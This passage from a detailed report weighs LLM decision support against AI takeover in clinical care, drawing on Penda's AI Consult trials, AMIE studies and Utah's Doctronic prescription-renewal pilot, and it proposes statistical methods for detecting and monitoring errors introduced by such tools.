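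The best-known evidence that this happens is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues published in October 2024. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using their usual reference sources either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

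The trial took place in late 2023, and later results show a smaller gap between physicians and the model. Everett and colleagues reused its cases and scoring to test whether the physician or the model should go first. They found that physicians working with the model scored close enough to the model alone that the difference could be due to chance. They attribute the improvement to how physicians and the model worked together, because the model alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial.

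Even so, the physicians did not improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trials, describes a similar result for decisions about treatment and care. Physicians who used GPT-4 did better than those who did not, but they took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

Newer models have strengthened the argument. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, argues that AI alone is likely to become better than physicians with AI at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of the essay's evidence. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

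Such gaps are partly due to how the tests are set up. In another comparison the essay cites, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the essay's four authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

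The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. Patients may prefer a physician, but that doesn't show that physicians make fewer mistakes than an LLM.

### When does pairing help?

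In experiments, people and AI working together usually don't do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales.

| Combination compared with | Difference (95% interval) |
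|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the people | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI with 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

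The same tool could therefore help a specialist do better than either would alone, while a less experienced clinician using it could do worse than the software alone but still much better than without it. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult, which fits that pattern. But neither Penda study measured what GPT-4o would have decided alone, so we lack the most important comparison for judging whether it should take over the decisions.

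Experts may also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. According to Medical Economics, the JAMA essay describes algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among highly trained people, to override software even after hearing that it is more accurate. The same clinician can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, rejecting sound advice about one patient and accepting bad advice about the next.

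Most of the pooled experiments differed from clinical work. They date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few could have used recent LLMs. Some participants were online workers or students, and about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Medical studies have had similar results, though. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely achieves its full potential.

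Letting one person make the final decision may be part of the problem. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that combined diagnoses from people and several LLMs. The combinations were the most accurate because people and models made different mistakes. This is a reason to keep human judgement, but not necessarily to let a clinician overrule the other opinions. However, combining diagnoses requires more than one opinion per patient, and a Penda clinic may have only one clinical officer free.

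### What written cases leave out

In a written case, somebody has already asked the right questions, examined the patient and recorded what matters, so the software only has to interpret the findings. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, which compiles comparisons of physicians and AI, notes that most of them use written cases and do not establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care.

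AI Consult relies on a clinician to examine the patient. It could suggest checking the heart of the baby in Nairobi who seemed to have a cold, but a clinician had to listen and recognise the murmur. The JAMA essay suggests that medicine could follow chess, where computers alone eventually surpassed teams of people and computers, but a chess program has complete information about the position on the board.

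The clearest warning against letting the system decide comes from Kano, Nigeria. Imposing every LLM recommendation about tests and prescriptions there would have changed many plans without, on average, bringing them closer to the physician's. A newer model might do better.

Supporters of letting the system decide can reply that software could collect the patient's history itself. Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, does this well in simulations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) listed ten warning symptoms for each test case that an interviewer might ask about. AMIE covered 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for two groups of clinicians. Good clinicians don't ask about every possible symptom, so a higher figure isn't always better, but AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate.

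AMIE's advantage was much less obvious with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know which plan came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

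The study tests whether AMIE, with only a typed conversation, can match clinicians who had that conversation and AMIE's list of diagnoses in advance and also met the patients. AMIE couldn't match them on the practical parts of the plan. Because the clinicians had AMIE's output, the study doesn't compare AMIE with unaided clinicians.

A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. With only 100 patients, though, that result is compatible with a true rate of safety stops of up to about 3%. The clinic also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where a missed warning could be especially serious.

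Higher scores may not improve patients' health either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, Ranji argues that medicine's decades of quality improvement work are a reason for caution. The Penda trial is a good example, because ratings were better but there was no clear reduction in treatment failures.

### One model, many patients

A system that made the decisions itself would repeat its mistakes more consistently than a group of clinicians would. Suppose a model mishandles a situation that comes up in one visit per 1,000. At Penda's rate of about 400,000 visits a year, it would make the same mistake 400 times a year. A patient who came back because the treatment hadn't worked would see the same software and might get the same answer. Under the current design, the patient might see another clinician, who might not make the same mistake.

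Clinicians share blind spots too, which weakens this argument. Unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions were common across Penda, and persuading 100 clinicians to change a habit is slow. But if a model doesn't account for Nairobi's altitude when interpreting oxygen levels, an engineer can correct its instructions once for every clinic.

The engineer first has to know about the problem. A clinician using a safety net sees both the patient and the advice, and may notice that they don't match. A takeover system may leave nobody to notice such a mismatch, since a patient who gets the wrong drug often can't tell that it's wrong.

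Adding a second AI to check the first doesn't guarantee a safer system, even if each performs well alone. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for AI teammates over AI doctors, cites a study in which combining the best individual AI agents lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%. A checker can also make the same mistakes as the first model.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing AI decision-making on a much smaller task. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions.

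According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It can't start a new treatment. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes high-risk medicines and that the software confirms the patient's identity, checks for reasons not to give the drug and refers uncertain cases to a clinician.

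The pilot's published results don't yet show how the system performs when it decides alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that physicians will review the output for the first 250 patients. When the state published five months of results, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors checking the system's work, so in practice it was using the draft design.

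According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals for every 100 requests. Some of the disagreements may have been trivial, but without a review, all of those renewals would have gone ahead.

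The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, the sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review. Physicians who see the system's answer before forming their own may also agree with it too readily. Even if the system made no dangerous errors in 250 patients, its true rate of dangerous errors could be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 patients in every 100,000.

The pilot's limits make one kind of mistake less dangerous. If the software wrongly withholds a safe renewal, a clinician reviews the case and the patient mainly loses time. But once the review phase is over, no clinician has to check the renewals the software approves, including any for unsafe drugs. The rate of wrong renewals therefore matters much more than how often the software agrees with physicians overall.

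Missing information could cause such mistakes. For example, a patient may not know that a recent kidney test makes a drug unsafe, but the result could be in the record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered making access to the patient's existing record a condition of the pilot. It compared the information available in the pilot with what American clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This is a fair standard, because a busy clinician may also approve a renewal without reading the whole record.

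The dispute is partly about who had a say in the pilot. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the physicians and other clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah felt blindsided by it. Some might have asked for a longer review or a shorter list of drugs if the state had consulted them first.

### Is sign-off a decision or a formality?

A developer can let the software do the work and ask a physician to approve it, instead of removing the clinician. Vedadi and colleagues tested this with a version of AMIE that interviews the patient but may not give a diagnosis or treatment advice. It writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads and edits the material, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

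Actors played the patients in 60 cases. Each case also went to an early-career physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who did the same job as AMIE. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether a person or the software had done the interview. They approved AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. They approved the same share of messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% of those from the early-career physicians.

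The physicians in this study clearly read the drafts, though a 93% approval rate alone could mean either that they barely read them or that most of the drafts were good. They thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically significant edits, and they consistently corrected invented details. Their review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

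Yet the physicians' careful edits didn't reliably improve AMIE's work. Independent evaluators judged that the edits made its diagnoses better in about four of the 60 cases (6.7%) and worse in about 13 (21.7%). The edits also tended to make its choice of tests worse, although they improved its follow-up plans. The same physicians improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 20% of cases.

Part of this may be regression to the mean, as Vedadi and colleagues point out. A very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better, whoever edits it. Evaluators may also have disagreed with the physicians about what belongs in a note. Still, the result fits the argument for takeover, because physicians improved the software's drafts less when those drafts were better.

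The physicians might have contributed more if they had been able to speak to the patient. AMIE missed about a third of the listed warning symptoms, and a physician rereading the conversation can't find answers to questions AMIE didn't ask. In one case, AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and cited the absence of pain there as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. If the patient had mentioned the pain, a physician could have found it in the conversation, but someone who read only the note would have found the argument convincing.

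Sign-off is therefore a real decision only when the physician has enough time and information to disagree, and can act on that disagreement. Physicians in the study had instructions to act as if they were responsible for the patient, and they had no other patients waiting. A physician with 40 drafts to approve before lunch would probably read them less closely. The study also used typed conversations with actors, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded it, so a clinic shouldn't assume that its physicians would catch as many invented details.

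### Takeover for small tasks

A middle position is to let software decide only when the task is narrow and the decision is reversible and checkable. A narrow task has clear limits and few possible answers. A decision is reversible if somebody can undo it before it causes lasting harm, and checkable if evidence independent of the software soon shows whether it was right.

Adjusting insulin for type 2 diabetes is close to being a task that a system could safely decide alone. In a 2023 trial described by Medical Economics, patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their doses reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The software sets a dose, the patient's next blood sugar reading shows the effect, and the dose can change again. An overdose can still be dangerous within hours, so the system needs firm limits on how far it can raise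 the dose.

Diagnosing a child's fever fails all three tests. There are many possible causes, a missed case of sepsis can kill quickly, and most children recover even if the treatment is wrong, so recovery is little evidence that the treatment was right. Utah's renewals fall in between. The choice is narrow, but an unsafe drug may do irreversible damage, and the patient may feel well while it does.

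The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues give this position some support. The researchers suggest giving AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people. Only three of the experiments they found divided the work this way, and the average result, though positive (+0.22), could easily have been due to chance.

An invented case shows how the designs differ. A 34-year-old woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and asks for another 90 days' supply. She is eight weeks pregnant but doesn't mention it, because she doesn't know that lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus. Someone has to ask whether she is pregnant before renewing the prescription.

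| Design | How the danger comes to light | If the software fails to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The clinician asks her, or consults the software and follows its advice to ask | The clinician may still ask |
| Safety net | The clinician asks her, or acts on a warning to ask | The clinician may still ask |
| Draft | The software asks her, or the clinician does before signing | The clinician may sign without asking |
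| Takeover | The software asks her | She gets the drug |

Takeover may not be the worst choice, even though the last column makes it look that way. Suppose clinicians remember to ask 70% of such patients about pregnancy, and the software asks 95%. A takeover system misses 5%. With a safety net, clinicians forget to ask 30%, and the software warns them about 95% of those. If they act on half of the warnings, about 16% of patients still get the drug. Clinicians would have to act on 88% of the warnings to do as well as the takeover system.

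The answer changes if the software is less reliable. If it brings up pregnancy with only 60% of patients, takeover misses 40% and the safety net misses 21%, even though clinicians still ignore half of the warnings. The calculation also assumes that the software's omissions are independent of the clinicians'. If clinicians start leaving the question to the software, the safety net will miss more patients than calculated here.

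A clinic could therefore sensibly use takeover for some renewals and a safety net for feverish children. It may not need an LLM for a task this narrow, because a form that can't be submitted without an answer about pregnancy would ensure that every patient is asked.

### Who answers for a mistake?

When an LLM tool serves as a safety net, the clinician is usually responsible for the final decision. Agweyu and colleagues state that treating clinicians in the Penda trial kept full responsibility for managing their patients. A clinical officer who followed a wrong red alert would therefore have been accountable for the decision, even though OpenAI had built the model and Penda had written its instructions.

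Clinicians can also get into trouble for refusing advice. If a patient is harmed after a clinician overrules a red alert, the record will contain a warning that seems correct in hindsight. A clinician who accepts wrong advice can at least partly excuse the mistake by pointing to the software's recommendation. Fear of blame could therefore push clinicians to comply, as Penda's ranking could, although neither Penda study measured this.

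If the system makes the decisions, there is no obvious person to hold responsible. In its summary of the JAMA essay, the medical reference service epocrates notes that regulation and liability both assume a supervising human, and that there is no payment category for care without a clinician. Utah dealt with part of this by contract. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to an agreement that includes safety and privacy protections. This doesn't necessarily settle whether an injured patient could sue.

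American medical device law also treats the designs differently. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, loosened the agency's approach to tools that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

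A takeover system can't qualify, because no clinician reviews its recommendation. A safety net such as AI Consult might, because its alert about metronidazole gave a reason that a clinician could check against a guideline and the child's test results. It is less clear whether an LLM's fluent explanation always counts as the basis for its advice, since the model may have reached its answer another way.

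Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article mentions automation bias. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk and the system's autonomy, so the article doesn't require a person to approve every decision.

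These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. An ethics committee still approved the trial, and an independent safety board could recommend stopping it. But Agweyu and colleagues set no formal rules for stopping the trial early based on its results because, they explain, the tool supported clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. Giving clinicians the final say therefore reduced scrutiny of the software, even though clinicians at Penda often followed its unsafe advice. A clinic that installed a similar tool outside a trial would have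 no safety board and would have to find the tool's mistakes itself.

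## How would errors introduced by the tool be detected?

Once a clinician accepts wrong advice from the tool, the mistake is hard to trace back to it. Suppose a clinician diagnoses pneumonia in a child and enters an antibiotic. The tool wrongly advises that the illness is viral, and the clinician deletes the drug. The final record shows pneumonia and no antibiotic, just as it would if the clinician had forgotten to prescribe one.

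To find the cause of an error, a reviewer needs the clinician's plan before the advice, the advice itself, and the plan afterwards. Even then, the reviewer can't be sure what the clinician would have done alone, because clinicians also change their plans without prompting. These records can also hide mistakes that a clinician learned from the tool earlier, because those mistakes are already in the plan before the advice appears. A reviewer would see them as the clinician's own errors that the tool failed to catch.

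### Six checks on one tool

Penda and outside researchers have looked for harm from AI Consult in at least six ways:

| Method | What people examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings, 2024 | The 31% or so of version 1 responses that clinicians rated | 0.5% thumbs down |
| Internal audit of version 1 | 99 responses | None unsafe |
| Physician panel, 2024 | 1,469 version 1 responses | 115 with harmful advice (7.8%) |
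| Staff safety reports, 2025 study | 20,589 visits with version 2 | Seven reports, none blaming the advice |
| Physician panel, 2025 trial | 1,000 red alerts from version 2 | 42 unsafe or inappropriate (4.2%) |
| Review of serious events, 2025 trial | 4,693 patients with version 2 | 14 hospitalised or dead, none attributed to the tool |

Only the two physician panels found harmful advice in more than a few cases, partly because most harmful advice doesn't end up hurting anyone. But the other methods would also have missed much of the harm that did occur.

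### Waiting for someone to notice

Any Penda employee can file a safety report, including for a near miss. Many reports come from the customer service team after a patient has had a problem that could be related to their care. During the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues counted 12 reports in ten weeks, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it.

Reports work well when the outcome is serious and the software has stored its advice. One of the five reports from the comparison group concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, who died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running in shadow mode, so the clinician saw none of them. Reviewers could tell afterwards that the alerts might have helped.

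But 12 reports in nearly 40,000 visits is only about 3 per 10,000. In the later trial, where research assistants phoned the patients, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths among 9,691 people, or 34 per 10,000. Six of those patients died. At that rate, about 24 patients in the 2025 study would have died, but the safety reports include only two deaths. Six deaths are too few for a precise estimate, and staff would have no reason to report the many deaths unrelated to a patient's care. Still, if the clinic never hears about a death, nobody can check whether the tool contributed to it.

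Less serious harm is even easier to miss. By the estimate used earlier to judge Penda's coaching, about 1.7% of visits with the tool began with an unsafe red response. If clinicians at least partly followed 60% of these responses, unsafe advice affected the care of about 200 patients during the study, but no one reported the tool as a cause of harm to any of them.

Most of these patients probably came to little harm. In the NHS study of medication reviews, Normand and colleagues had a clinician judge what would happen if someone followed the model's faulty recommendations without checking them. About 92% would have caused no harm or only mild harm. But this also means that patients and their clinicians had little reason to report a problem.

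Clinicians' ratings have the same weakness, because clinicians can't give a thumbs down to harmful advice they don't recognise as harmful. Ratings are more useful for spotting sudden problems. In the first two weeks of the 2025 study, while Penda was still correcting the instructions, about 13% of ratings were thumbs down. After that, the weekly figure stayed between 4% and 7%. Watching for a jump back to 13% would be a quick and inexpensive way to detect an update that had gone wrong.

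### Why did two reviews disagree?

Penda's internal audit used the right kind of evidence, comparing the notes written before the advice, the model's response and the final record for 100 random visits. One visit had too little documentation to judge. Penda's quality team scored the other 99 responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), giving 64 of them a 5, 21 a 4, 14 a 3 and none a lower score. Penda's leaders cited the audit as one reason they were confident about rolling the tool out more widely.

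The physicians who later reviewed 1,469 visits found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. If that rate had applied to the audit, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 responses would have been 0.922^99, or about 0.0003. The two reviews must therefore have differed in what they examined or how they judged it.

Penda's team may have had a higher threshold for harm. The panel rated only 2.5% of responses as major safety concerns, and at that rate the chance of finding none in 99 responses would be 8%. But the team's written definition of harm was broad and included unnecessary tests and treatments that did not suit local clinics. It did not mention failing to raise a critical diagnosis, a problem in 37 of the panel's 115 harmful cases. That omission does not fully explain the difference between the two reviews, because excluding those cases leaves at least 78 harmful responses (5.3%), and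 at that rate the chance of finding none in 99 would still be less than 0.5%.

The type of response may matter more. The panel read only answers to the prompt for a full consultation, which run to several paragraphs and so leave more room for mistakes. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the interview study at Penda, gives monthly figures for each prompt. From February to April 2024, clinicians used the full consultation prompt alone in about 16% of the visits in which they used the tool. More often they asked for a one-paragraph summary or a management plan.

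The audit seems to have covered all of these prompts. If only the full consultation prompt ever produced harmful advice, the overall rate would have been about 1.2%, and the chance of finding none in 99 responses would have been 30%. That assumption is extreme, since a management plan can easily include the wrong drug. If the other prompts produced harmful advice half as often as the full consultation, the chance would have been 1%.

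The reviewers also differed. Penda's team was judging its employer's tool, which may have made the team more lenient. The panel may have been too strict in places, since one physician contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. All the physicians passed the test for joining the panel, but the test was forgiving. They could differ slightly from the reference answers on up to half of the questions, as long as no answer was far off.

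A change of model is a less likely explanation. Agweyu and colleagues report that GPT-4o generated the responses from July to September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so an early audit may have covered an older model, but there is little reason to expect an older model to be safer.

The prompts and the threshold for harm together could plausibly explain most of the gap. To test this, Penda could give the outside physicians the 99 audited responses mixed with responses from the later review, without saying which were which. The physicians worked in batches of 30, so this would add only three or four batches.

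The audit found no unsafe responses among 99, but that sample is too small to be very reassuring. The true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### What before-and-after review misses

Even a large review like this has gaps. The model gave 1,880 responses during the 1,469 visits, and the panel judged only the first one in each visit, leaving about 400 later ones unreviewed. The panel also looked only for changes to what the clinician had written, so it would miss a sound idea that the clinician dropped before typing it because the model hadn't mentioned it.

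The tool can also sway reviewers. In the NHS study, the clinician could see the model's answer while judging each patient. To estimate how much this mattered, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on the same records. When the model had flagged a patient at first, it did so again 96.4% of the time. When it had raised no concern at first, it gave the same result only 62.9% of the time.

A clinician who judged independently should agree with a new run of the tool about as often as with the original run. The researchers calculated that a new run would match the clinician's verdict for 87.8% of patients, but the answer on the screen matched it for 95.7%. The difference of 7.9 percentage points suggests that the clinician leaned towards whichever answer was on the screen.

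Reviewers who see the tool's response first may accept the same convincing mistakes as the clinicians they are checking. They can avoid this by writing down their own plan before they see the response, although that takes longer.

### Comparing advice that clinicians saw with advice they didn't

To estimate what clinicians would have done alone, researchers need similar visits where the tool ran in shadow mode, producing advice that nobody saw. Physicians could pick out the unsafe responses in these visits and in the visits where clinicians saw the advice, then compare how often the final record contains the unsafe action.

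Suppose clinicians make the error contained in an unsafe response in 60% of cases when they see the response and 40% when they don't. The advice would then have introduced the error in about 20% of cases, and clinicians would have made it anyway in the other 40%. Detecting this difference takes about 95 unsafe responses in each group. If 4.2% of red responses are unsafe, physicians would have to read about 4,500 red responses across both groups to find that many. Penda stored the responses from both groups in 2025, so it could make this comparison without a new trial.

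A comparison group can also reveal mistakes that clinicians have learned from the tool, if researchers compare all visits and not just those with unsafe advice. But there is no comparison group once every clinician has access. The group can also shrink by accident, as in the 2025 trial, when a configuration error briefly gave some control-group clinicians access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits. The software therefore needs to record what appeared on each screen as well as each clinician's group.

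After a full rollout, the software could withhold a small share of its alerts at random. Comparing the same clinicians' work with and without alerts would reduce the influence of differences between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues rejected this kind of alternation for their trial because clinicians could carry over what they had learned from the tool. Carryover is a serious problem for measuring the tool's total effect, but a smaller one for measuring what happens immediately after an alert. Random withholding would still miss mistakes clinicians had learned from the tool, since they would make those mistakes whether or not an alert appeared.

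Hiding a red alert about an infant's oxygen level would be indefensible. Withholding yellow alerts is easier to justify because clinicians can already leave them unopened, and withholding green checkmarks is easier still. The software could sometimes replace the checkmark with a neutral sign that the check has finished. If clinicians then corrected more of their own mistakes, the checkmark had been falsely reassuring them.

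### Planting errors

Researchers can also plant errors, as in the trial in Pakistan, and see who catches them. They should not do this with real patients, but they could use a test copy of the record system. Penda and its software supplier offer one that includes AI Consult, for a set-up fee of $700 and up to $500 a month. If 100 clinicians each saw four wrong alerts among a larger number of correct ones, Penda could estimate the share of wrong alerts they reject to within about five percentage points, or slightly more because each clinician's answers tend to be similar.

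Such a test shows whether clinicians can recognise the mistakes that worry the clinic most, though they may be more careful when they know it is a test. It can't show how often the tool gives bad advice.

Researchers could instead test the software by planting mistakes in the notes. For example, they could take a correct record, add a drug that the patient is allergic to, and see whether the treatment check still returns green. Since they would know every altered record contained an error, they could measure directly how many the tool misses. The planted errors should resemble mistakes that clinicians make, as this one does, or the result will be a poor guide to how the tool performs in ordinary visits.

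### Using an LLM to sort the cases

Most of these methods take a lot of physicians' time, which an LLM grader could reduce. In the NHS study, a second LLM compared the model's answers with a list of problems based on the clinician's review. When the second LLM regraded the same answer, its scores varied about a fifth as much as the model's scores varied from run to run. But a consistent grader can still repeat the same mistake, and few clinics have a list of correct answers to give it.

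A safer use of the grader is to select which responses physicians read. Suppose 90 of 2,250 responses are unsafe, and the grader flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the rest. Physicians would then read 288 responses and find 72 of the 90. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged responses, because the 18 unsafe ones left there are the kind the grader misses.

### What can zero events rule out?

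Agweyu and colleagues reviewed serious events in the trial thoroughly. Research assistants from outside Penda used the phone calls to look for possible events. A study physician reviewed each one with the lead investigator, and the panel of family doctors then decided on the cause. The independent safety board received a report of every serious event within 48 hours. The panel attributed none of the 33 serious events to the tool.

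A trial can have no events even when the risk is above zero. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3 ÷ *n*, or about 6 per 10,000 for the 4,693 patients in the group with the tool. Penda has roughly 240,000 visits a year of the kinds covered in the 2025 study, so the tool could contribute to about 150 hospitalisations or deaths a year without contradicting the trial's result.

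The limit also assumes that the reviewers would recognise every event the tool caused. If they would recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 13 per 10,000. The tool's role can be very hard to recognise. For example, if a child's pneumonia gets worse after the tool wrongly approves a plan with no antibiotic, the hospital admission will look like the natural course of the illness.

Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide what caused each event. But that comparison is much less precise, and can't rule out a near doubling of serious events (about 34 extra per 10,000 patients).

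Blinding also makes it harder to attribute errors to the tool. The physicians who judged treatment failures did not see the tool's output, so they couldn't favour or blame the tool, but they also couldn't connect a failure to a particular piece of advice. Reviewers can avoid this bias and still look for a cause if they first decide whether the care was wrong and only then open the log.

A safety board can act quickly on an obvious danger, but it depends on the same data. The trial's board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients, about half of whom would have been in the tool group. With no attributed events in 500 patients, the true rate could still have been as high as 60 per 10,000.

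### When the model or its instructions change

These results apply to one version of the tool. Penda keeps the instructions under version control, so it can trace each alert to the wording that produced it, but it still has to test each new version.

Changes that look like improvements can make the model's answers worse. In the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 with medium reasoning and 0.435 with high reasoning, because the extra reasoning led to more false alarms. New instructions can also have side effects. In one example from the 2024 review at Penda, the model's advice reflected the wording of its instructions rather than what the patient needed.

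Testers should run each case several times. When Normand and colleagues ran the same records ten times, only 14% of patients got highly consistent scores. A new version could therefore look better or worse than the old one by chance.

Testers can also change one detail in a patient's record and see whether the advice changes when it should. At Penda, they could add a pregnancy and check that the tool now warns about drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. Normand and colleagues instead tested a detail that should make no difference. They added a line describing the same patient as White, Asian or Black, and found almost identical average scores.

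If the current version gives unsafe advice in 4% of cases, about 550 test cases per version would usually detect a doubling to 8%. The people who write the tool's instructions shouldn't see all of these cases, or they may improve the test results without making the tool safer. Re-testing can't show how clinicians will respond to the new version's advice.

### If the software makes the decision

Errors introduced by a safety-net tool are easier to detect because the clinician makes a decision before seeing the tool's feedback. But with AI Consult, earlier alerts may already have influenced the first treatment plan, so reviewers need the record from every check, not just the last one.

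A takeover system makes it much easier to tell who made a decision. If it renews an unsafe drug, the log records that the software did it, and nobody has to guess whether a clinician would have done the same. But the mistake may go unnoticed because there is no independent decision to compare with the software's.

A tool that writes drafts for clinicians can be the hardest kind to check. The clinician's edits show what they disagreed with, but if they sign the draft unchanged, nobody knows what they would have written without it.

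The operator of a takeover or draft system could get independent decisions by sending a random sample of cases to clinicians who don't see the software's answer. Another clinician would judge any disagreements without knowing which decision came from the software. In Utah's pilot, for example, physicians could decide on 1,000 renewal requests before learning what the system recommended. If the system made no dangerous errors on those requests, its true rate of such errors would probably be below 0.3%. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 requests with no dangerous errors, so it would make sense to sample more heavily from riskier drugs and patients.

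Logs are also useful after someone finds a mistake. In the NHS study, the model misdescribed the heart drug Monomil XL for three patients, implying in one case that it contained a blood thinner, in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and in the third that it was an opioid. A report about one patient would not have revealed the other two errors, but searching the stored answers for the drug's name would have found them.

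### A monitoring plan

In their 2026 review of the tool's safety, Agweyu and colleagues call for continuous monitoring, similar to the way regulators track drugs after approval. A network of Penda's size could combine the methods like this:

| Activity | Sample | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review random visits, including those with only green responses | 400 a month | Whether harmful advice has doubled from 4% to 8% |
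| Physicians compare yellow advice that clinicians saw with advice withheld at random | About 4,500 responses a year, half of them withheld | Whether unsafe advice raises unsafe actions from 40% to 60% |
| Staff phone patients 3 and 14 days after the visit | 1,000 patients a month | If no events are attributed to the tool in a year, a limit of 2.5 per 10,000 |
| Clinicians work through invented cases with some wrong alerts | Four wrong alerts per clinician, twice a year | The share they reject, to within about five points |
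| Engineers test each new model or set of instructions | 550 cases, several runs each | Whether unsafe advice has doubled from 4% to 8% |

The second row assumes that yellow advice is unsafe about as often as red advice, which nobody has measured. The monthly reviews would provide a first estimate.

The monthly review also needs a rule for when to act. If harmful advice normally appears in 4% of visits, physicians would expect to find it in 16 of 400. They would find 26 or more by chance in only about 1% of months, so a count of 26 could trigger an investigation. If the true rate doubled to 8%, the chance of reaching that count in the first month would be almost 90%.

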